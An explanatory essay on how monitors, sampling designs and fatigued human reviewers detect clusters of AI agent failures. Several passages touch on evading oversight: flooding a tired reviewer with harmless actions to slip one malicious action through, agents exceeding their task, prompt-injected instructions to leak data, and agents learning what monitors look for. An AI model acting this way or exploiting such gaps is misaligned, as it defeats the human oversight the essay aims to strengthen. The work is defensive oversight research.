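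Hospitals face the same choice with X-rays. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using working patterns from a hospital in Hamburg. An AI model ranked the X-rays by urgency but missed 18% of collapsed lungs, the most urgent condition. The table gives the time from X-ray to finished report for patients with a collapsed lung.

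| Order of work | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes |
| Most urgent first, ranked by AI | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| The same, with a limit on waiting | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Most urgent first, with perfect ranking | 30.3 minutes | 320 minutes |

Making the AI more sensitive didn't shorten the longest wait, which rose to 1,293 minutes when the AI missed only 5% of collapsed lungs. The more sensitive AI wrongly flagged more patients, so a missed case probably had more X-rays ahead of it. The simulated radiologist cleared the whole list once a day, which kept the longest waits down, so waits could be much longer in an alert queue that nobody ever empties.

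The limit on waiting moved an X-ray to the front once it had waited too long. This removed most of the increase in the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average wait. But during a large cluster, dozens of alerts could reach the limit together, and the reviewer would again be taking the oldest first.

Even an accurate ranking can delay the review of problems it wasn't designed to find. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models several AI tools that each look for a different disease. Patients with those diseases can get faster attention, but urgent patients whose conditions none of the tools detect may wait longer. A new kind of AI failure could end up at the bottom of a severity ranking for the same reason.

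Evidence from real queues is harder to interpret. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then again with an AI ranking and a tool that drafted reports. The average time from the start of the session to a finished report fell from 876 to 82 minutes. But it fell by 89% even for normal X-rays, which the ranking should have delayed, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the ranking, probably faster report writing.

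### Can faster work and more oversight make things worse?

Bartolucci and Vivo use a queueing model to show how AI help can lengthen waits. In their main example, a task takes a person one hour on average. With AI, the person spends 30 minutes checking a draft, but 15% of tasks come back later because of an error the check missed, and fixing it takes more than two hours on average. Human time per task falls to 51 minutes on average but becomes much more variable.

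If one task arrives every two hours on average, the wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, which cancels out the nine minutes saved on each task. AI shortens the wait only if the team's utilisation without it would be above about 76%. An AI summary that speeds up most alert reviews could also lengthen the wait if its mistakes occasionally lead to long investigations.

The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. A minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm of missed errors will skip drafts that seem fairly safe. In one example, making risky drafts more common raised the risk at which checking was worthwhile from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer would check a draft with a 20% chance of an error in the first setting but not in the second. If a cluster of failures reaches the queue, reviewers who behave this way will lower their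 standards just as risky drafts become more common.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewer fatigue. In its simulation, an automatic guard allows some of an AI agent's actions and sends the rest to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity limit, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. The simulation used 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

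| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Someone could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions and a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that escalated 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. A fault that produces dozens of harmless alerts could have the same effect without an attacker.

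Both papers present models, not experiments on people. Turan says the safest share falls below 100% because of how the simulated reviewer tires. In the simulation, reliability depends only on the number of reviews done, so the reviewer never recovers after a break. Turan knows of no study that has measured how fast people tire when reviewing agents' actions. These results are good reasons to run such a study, but a company shouldn't use 64% as a target.

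Some evidence suggests that real reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid on average.

### Do people miss rare problems more often?

Psychologists have studied this by asking people to look for a target in hundreds of images. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

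If a reviewer had an independent 30% chance of missing each of three sampled serious events, they would miss all three 2.7% of the time. But events in a cluster often resemble each other. A reviewer who doesn't recognise the first as serious may misjudge the other two for the same reason, so the chance of missing all three could be close to 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. This suggests reviewers could recognise many of the rare failures they miss, but are too ready to decide that nothing is wrong.

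The effect may be smaller for people who read AI logs. In the experiments, it was much stronger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and log reviewers seldom get such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. On the other hand, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images in most of the low-prevalence conditions, and serious failures in AI logs may be far rarer. All of these experiments tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a long transcript.

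Inattention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

### Does a cluster make the next event easier to spot?

A reviewer who has just found several failures should expect more, and experiments suggest that this expectation helps reviewers find them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among shapes resembling the letter L. Only 10% of 250 images contained a T. In one version, the researchers added a burst of 50 extra images halfway through, half of them containing a T, and told the students after each whether it had contained one. In the other, they scattered 50 extra images,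 all containing a T, among the original 250. Students found more of the original Ts in both versions than without extra images, and the two versions helped about equally.

But the benefit applies mainly to the kind of target that appears often. In a later experiment, 81 people looked for either a T or an O, and one of these letters appeared in 80% of the scattered extra images. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change small enough to be chance. So a cluster of agents deleting files may make a reviewer better at noticing the next deletion without helping them notice an agent copying passwords.

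A cluster could even hide other problems. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people looked for particular objects and for anything in certain categories. When both were equally common, people missed 9% of the particular objects and 23% of the category targets. When the particular objects were four times as common, people missed 5% of them and 37.5% of the category targets.

People can also stop searching a single item too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes "satisfaction of search", a term from radiology for missing further targets after finding the first. A reviewer who finds one unauthorised command in a transcript might miss a second one later on.

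Companies could try to create the useful effect deliberately by adding known failures to the queue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images didn't improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. Test items also take up reviewing time, which is scarcest during a cluster.

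The irregular timing of alerts may matter less than their number and content. *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks* compared regular and irregular timing in a task where 96% of signals needed no response. People detected fewer of the signals that did need a response over time with both kinds of timing, but they responded more readily and more quickly when the timing was irregular. Shenfield, Beanland and Apthorp (2020), in *Temporal predictability does not impact attentional blink performance*, found no significant difference between fixed and random timing among 30 students. Their task tests brief lapses of attention, so it is weaker evidence about long shifts. Neither study tested a quiet week followed by a sudden rush.

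Whether a cluster helps probably depends on what the reviewer decides about the first few alerts. A reviewer who decides they are real will look harder for similar ones, but one who thinks they are false alarms may dismiss the rest without reading them properly. In the experiment with two targets, Becker and colleagues never told 38 of the 81 people which of the extra images contained a target. Those people still got better at finding the more common target, but they missed about 30% of the targets in the extra images, and a missed target can't raise expectations. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly dismisses the first alerts of a cluster has little reason to expect more real ones.

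### Dismissed flags and routine approvals

Anthropic has described both an overloaded queue and wrong dismissals. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one its monitors flagged. Problems built up faster than staff could fix or remove them. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. This stopped new work from arriving so that the people who review and repair environments could catch up.

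Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed or whether workload was the cause, so this isn't direct evidence of alert fatigue. But a single wrong dismissal can let the same failure recur in every later run of that environment.

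*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes what happens when a coding agent asks for permission too often. Some users turn the restrictions off. Others write rules that are far too broad, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". Users also approve commands they don't fully understand, which the researchers attribute to a lack of expertise, fatigue or both.

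OpenAI responded by having a second AI agent review the requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under the old system. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so only three requests reached a person.

If those seven rejections were right, about 1% of the requests should have been rejected. People in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of targets when targets were that rare. Someone who approved every request without reading it would have been right about 99% of the time.

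The reviewing agent makes mistakes too. In tests with artificial examples, it caught 90.3% of cases in which the coding agent went too far in trying to finish a task, and 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions tried to make it run malicious code or leak data. The researchers warn that the reviewing agent isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. But the system does use clustering as a warning sign, automatically stopping the coding agent's run after repeated rejections.

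## Which sampling designs catch clusters at the same cost?

Suppose a team can read 1,000 entries from a log of 100,000. The log covers 20 days and 100 accounts, each with ten sessions of 100 entries. It contains one cluster of 100 serious events, all from one account that had its ten sessions on the same day. Every tenth entry in those sessions is serious. A reviewer can recognise an event from its own entry. An automated monitor has flagged 1,000 entries, including 60 of the serious ones.

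The table compares sampling designs that each use an average of 1,000 readings. The last column gives the standard deviation of the team's estimate of the number of serious events. The true number is 100. All the designs give the right estimate on average if the team weights its findings correctly.

| What the team reads | Chance of finding the cluster | Average share of its events read | Standard deviation of the estimate |
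|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random entries | 63% | 1% | 99 |
| One random entry from each session | 65% | 1% | 95 |
| Ten whole sessions | 10% | 1% | 313 |
| 500 flagged entries and 500 others | Almost 100% | 30% | 89 |
| The same, if the monitor flags none of the cluster | 40% | 0.5% | 140 |
| About 570 random entries, then the whole account behind any serious event | 43% | 43% | 114 |
| About 940 random entries, then 100 more from the account behind any serious event | 61% | 7% | 103 |

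Whether the monitor recognises the failures matters far more than how evenly the team spreads its reading.

### Spreading the sample

In stratified sampling, a team divides the log into parts and reads a set number of random entries from each. It could read 50 entries from each day, ten from each account or one from each session. In the invented log, any of these raises the chance of finding the cluster by at most two percentage points, because the sample still contains one serious event on average and stratifying only stops the sampled entries from bunching together by chance.

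Stratifying by session helps more when serious events make up more of each affected session. If a share d of the entries in each affected 100-entry session is serious, 100 serious events take up 1/d sessions, and reading one random entry from every session finds the cluster with probability 1 − (1 − d)^(1/d). That probability is 65% when d is a tenth, 75% when d is a half, and 100% when the events fill a single session.

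A team can also read a larger share of some strata than of others. Suppose one model version produced 80,000 of the entries and four newer ones produced 5,000 each. If the team reads 200 entries from each version, it has a 98% chance of finding a cluster of 100 events in a new version, but only a 22% chance if the cluster is in the main one. This allocation makes sense if new versions are more likely to fail in new ways. To estimate the total, the team has to count each event it finds in a new version as 25 and each event it finds in the main version as 400.

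For live checks, a fixed quota per hour or day also makes the timing easier to predict.

### Whole sessions or short excerpts?

A reviewer who reads whole sessions sees each event in context but has only a 10% chance of finding the hypothetical cluster, because it affects ten of the 1,000 sessions. If all 100 events were in one session, the chance would be 1%.

Excerpts can provide context with less reading. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) say in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that reading about five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. Suppose the team divides every session into ten excerpts of ten entries and reads 100 excerpts at random. Each excerpt from an affected session contains one serious event, so the chance of finding the cluster is again 63%. If the ten events in each affected session instead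 filled a single excerpt, the chance would fall to 10%, the same as for whole sessions.

### Reading risky entries more often

In the fourth row of the table, the team reads half of the flagged entries and about one in 198 of the others. It will almost certainly find the cluster, since it reads about 30 of the 60 flagged events.

To estimate the total, the team uses inverse-probability weighting, which counts each sampled event as one divided by its chance of selection. A flagged event counts as 2 and an unflagged one as 198. In 82% of samples, the team finds none of the 40 unflagged events and estimates a total of about 60. In the other 18%, it finds at least one and estimates about 260 or more. So the team becomes much better at finding the cluster but only slightly better at estimating its size.

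A poor monitor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every entry has some chance of being selected. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes the point about bias for classifiers that sort online comments into strata, because a person still makes the final decision on each sampled comment. If the team read only flagged entries, no weighting could account for the 40 events in unflagged entries.

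Pinterest has used a design like this every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The chance of selecting a post is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no post has a zero chance. A language model then labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4 for the same number of labels.

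Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In the researchers' simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when they raised the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the riskiest posts, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violations among low-scoring posts then had enormous weights. When the researchers made the score much less accurate, the interval grew by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average.

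Labelling mistakes are a bigger problem because weighting can't correct them. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly labelling 0.1% of harmless content makes about half of the apparent violations false. The invented log has the same rate of serious events, so a reviewer who wrongly marked one harmless entry in a thousand as serious would roughly double the estimate. In the weighted design, a single mistake on an unflagged entry adds 198 to the estimate.

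### Following up on a serious event

In *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, Thompson (1989) proposed a design for rare things that occur in groups, such as endangered birds or mineral deposits. To use it on AI logs, a team first decides which entries count as neighbours, for example all entries from the same account. It then reads a random sample, and whenever it finds a serious event, it reads the neighbours too. If any of those are serious, it reads their neighbours, and continues until it finds no more serious events.

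With an initial sample of 1,000 entries, the team still finds the invented cluster 63% of the time. When it does, it reads all 100 events, so the average share of the events it reads rises from 1% to 63%. The follow-up adds about 990 readings each time the team finds the cluster, or about 630 on average. To stay within the original budget, the team has to cut the initial sample to about 570 entries, which lowers the chance of finding the cluster to 43%.

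Thompson's cost formula allows for neighbouring entries that take less time to examine. If a reviewer already familiar with the account could read its entries in a quarter of the usual time, the initial sample could be about 860 entries, with a 58% chance of catching the cluster.

How many events the follow-up finds depends heavily on which entries count as neighbours. If only the entries immediately before and after an event counted, the follow-up would stop at once, because each event has nine harmless entries on either side. The same rule would find all 100 events with about 100 extra readings if they came in a row.

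A simple average is badly wrong after a follow-up. A team that starts with 1,000 entries and finds the cluster will have read about 1,990, of which 100, or 5%, are serious. The true rate is 0.1%. Thompson corrects for this with a modified version of a standard method, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. If the initial sample has n of the log's N entries and a cluster has m events, the sample includes at least one of them with probability

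π = 1 − C(N − m, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each cluster found counts as m/π events. Here π is 63.4%, so the estimate is 158 if the team finds the cluster and zero if it doesn't, which averages 100.

Thompson tested adaptive sampling on imaginary maps of 400 squares. In one, only nine squares contained any objects, but two of those contained more than 80 each. On that map, adaptive sampling was between 2.8 and 13.9 times as efficient as a random sample of the same expected size. On another map, which recorded only whether a square contained anything, it did worse than random sampling until the initial sample reached about 50 squares, an eighth of the map. Serious events in a log are usually recorded as yes or no too, and most teams can't read an eighth of their logs. Adaptive sampling can still help them learn about a cluster, but it is a poor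 way to measure the overall rate.

A team can also stratify the initial sample, as *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) describes. According to *Adaptive Cluster Sampling Design with Primary and Secondary Units* (Thompson, 1989), strata alone are often not enough because nobody can predict where the clusters will be. The design in that paper samples large units and then smaller units inside them, much as a team might sample sessions and then entries.

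The benefit also depends on how rare and how tightly grouped the events are. *Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs* (2013) works out these conditions and applies them to catches of thresher sharks in California. If each of the other 99 accounts in the invented log contained a single serious event, an initial sample of 1,000 would find about one of those events. The team would then read about 990 more entries from that account and find no others.

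*Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018) notes the drawback that nobody knows in advance how long a follow-up will take. In a real incident, a follow-up could overwhelm a small team. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives the example of 5,000 flags arriving where people review about 50 trajectories a week, a backlog of almost two years.

Salehi and Smith (2005), in *Two-stage sequential sampling*, developed an alternative that doesn't use neighbours and keeps the final sample within a reasonable limit. For yes-or-no events, they found it more efficient than conventional sampling in nearly all cases. In an AI log, a team can limit follow-up more simply by reading only 100 more random entries from the account, as in the last row of the table. When the team finds the invented cluster, it will then see about ten more events, enough to show that the account is a problem. The chance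 of finding the cluster falls only from 63% to 61%.

### Detecting bursts

Burst detectors raise an alarm when events arrive unusually fast. They would be useless on a 1% sample of the invented log, because the sample would contain only one serious event on average. They need a signal for every entry, and at this volume only automated monitors can provide that.

The monitor's 940 false flags average 47 a day. On the day of the cluster, the monitor raises about 107 flags. The account responsible has almost 70 flags, while other accounts have about nine each. Counting flags by day or by account would reveal the cluster.

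Smaller clusters are harder to distinguish from chance. At about two flags an hour, the chance of seven or more in a particular hour is 0.4%, but about two of the log's 480 hours would reach seven by chance. If a team raises an alarm only when one clock hour has at least ten flags, the chance of a false alarm over the 20 days is about 2%. A **scan statistic** is the largest number of flags in any window of a chosen length. With an hour-long window that can start at any moment, the chance of a false alarm is about 12%.

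A **cumulative sum** detects small increases that last. Each day, the team adds the number of flags minus an allowance to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose the allowance is 51 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 35. If flags rise from 47 to 55 a day, the alarm will sound after about nine days on average, although 55 flags wouldn't stand out on any one day. False alarms would occur once every few years if daily counts followed a Poisson distribution.

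Self-exciting models, such as the Hawkes process, don't need a fixed window. The team fits the model to flags from ordinary weeks, then looks for periods when each flag seems to lead to more flags than usual. However, a rise in the underlying rate of flags can produce the same pattern, as it can in human activity.

All three methods need a baseline that allows for busy hours and new model versions. They will also produce too many false alarms if the team assumes days are independent. Dobi and colleagues, who alert staff when a weekly average changes by more than a set amount, treat independence as a best case. If the correlation between daily rates is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day, a weekly average has about 2.4 times the variance it would have if days were independent.

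A detector also can't respond to a failure that the monitor doesn't flag. A campaign that was already under way when the team set its baseline and continued at a steady rate would look normal.

### Using cheap rules to choose what to audit

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) limit the cost of auditing by having a language model check only the actions that match a set of simple rules, which they call a gate. The rules cover risky actions and risky sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The researchers also have the same model repeatedly rewrite the rules and the audit instructions after showing it unsafe runs that the system missed and safe runs that it wrongly flagged.

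The researchers tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Gate with the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Gate with the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The improved gate needed about 71% fewer audits than checking everything and caught 59 unsafe runs, compared with 66 for the full audit. Ten runs were caught only by the full audit and three only by the gated one, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.09). In five of the ten, the gate had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. These actions included a software upgrade, a final report and two clicks in a browser. In the other five, the auditing model saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

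The detection rates include some accidental detections. The auditing model's provider sometimes refused to process a request because it contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the gated system's 59 detections were based only on refusals. Without them, its rate could be as low as 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for the full audit.

More than half of the test runs were unsafe, a much higher share than in an ordinary log. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1.2% of the runs flagged by the gated system would be unsafe, and about 0.7% of those flagged by the full audit, so people would still have to sort through many false alarms.

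The skipped actions are the main concern for clusters. If the runs in a cluster all did their damage through browser clicks that the rules ignore, the system could miss every one of them. The team could limit this risk by also auditing a random 5% of the skipped actions, which would add about 0.3 audits per run and let the team estimate how much the gate misses.

### Measuring what a scanner misses

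In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that look for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks for AI agents, such as answers the agent could look up. To check the scanners, people graded a stratified sample of transcripts, with a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged from each benchmark. The researchers then used inverse-probability weighting to correct for oversampling flagged transcripts.

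Weighting can change the result substantially. In the sample, people confirmed 20 cases of unclear instructions about answer format, and one scanner had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. After weighting, its estimated detection rate was 25%, because each unflagged case represented many transcripts that nobody had read. A company that calculated its monitor's detection rate without weighting could be just as far off.

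Even the weighted figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 51%. The researchers estimate that a useful measurement of a detection rate requires about 100 confirmed violations, but they had 62, 20, 19 and 10 for the four flaws. If 10% of transcripts contain a violation, graders would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100. The graders could also see the scanners' results, which may have influenced their grades.

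Showing that a flaw is uncommon takes less reading. According to Mohl and colleagues, about 75 transcripts with no confirmed violation can rule out a violation rate of 5% or more if human graders catch 80% of violations. With a scanner that catches 50%, it takes about 120. Both figures assume that transcripts are independent, so a team needs more if its transcripts come from only a few days or tasks.

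### Why keep some of the sample random?

Every design that relies on a monitor is weak where the monitor is wrong, and following up known failures finds only more of the same kind. A random sample doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a failure looks like. Random sampling also makes it harder for an agent or user to avoid review by learning what the monitor looks for.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. It warns that a monitor can change which cases reach people while its interface stays the same. A fall in flags could mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor has got worse, and the team can only tell which by checking the unflagged sample.

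The team will be slow to find new kinds of cluster if it reads only a small share of entries at random. If it reads 200 of its 1,000 entries at random, it has an 18% chance of finding a cluster of 100 events that the monitor doesn't recognise. If a similar cluster occurred in every 20-day period, the team would have a 97% chance of finding at least one within a year, but it would probably miss a cluster that occurred only once.

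In the largest logs, people can't read enough for this to work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, while people read about 50. Even if all 50 were chosen at random, the chance of including any from a cluster of 1,000 bad transcripts would be at most 0.1%. At that scale, a capable monitor, preferably one that doesn't miss the same things as the first monitor, has to read most of the random sample, and people can check some of its judgments.

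The random share is also the easiest to drop during a busy week, because it rarely finds anything. A team that spends that time on follow-up during an incident loses its best chance of noticing a second, unrelated problem.

### Testing with planted failures

A team can find out what its reviewers miss by planting known failures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that the US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester already knows. It proposes that AI companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity and measure what share gets past both monitors and people. Researchers have tested monitors this way, but nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

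In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend adding artificial failures and replays of near misses to the stream of items that people approve. For real past cases, they suggest comparing what reviewers catch with plenty of time to what they catch under a normal workload. The difference shows how much the workload reduces what reviewers catch.

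A planted failure can go undetected because nobody selected it or because a reviewer didn't recognise it, and testing these separately takes less work. To test selection, the team can mark 100 entries in a copy of the log, run its sampling program thousands of times and count how often it picks at least one marked entry. Nobody has to read the entries, and the team can compare scattered entries with entries from one hour, session or account. If the program samples 1% of entries, it should pick at least one marked entry in 63% of runs for every arrangement. If the rate is much lower for one arrangement, the program isn't sampling the way the team thinks it is.

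Testing recognition requires people, so the team should plant failures in the material reviewers are about to read. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 single failures, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. The team should then plant 20 clusters of five similar failures. If reviewers miss each failure independently 30% of the time, they will almost never miss a whole cluster. If they catch or miss all five together, because they either recognise that kind of failure or don't, they will miss about six of the 20 clusters.

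The timing of live checks needs a separate test. The team could stage 100 harmless imitations of misbehaviour, each lasting an hour, at random times that include nights and weekends. A reviewer who checks at Poisson times, once an hour on average, should miss about 37 of them, while one whose gaps have the same average but follow the heavy-tailed Lomax distribution from the earlier example should miss about 58. A hundred trials are enough to detect a difference that large.

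A test with planted failures also needs clean material for comparison, because an alarm on a planted failure doesn't count as catching it if the monitor raises alarms just as often on clean material. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked on 100 sets of artificial financial documents with one known error each and 20 sets without errors. The results for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

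The failures also have to be realistically hard to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a sensible-looking test with cancelled charges wouldn't have revealed this. Participants fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Some missed a defect even after producing evidence that could have revealed it.

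The results will probably be too favourable, because people read more carefully when they suspect a test. The team also has to remove the planted failures before it estimates the real failure rate.
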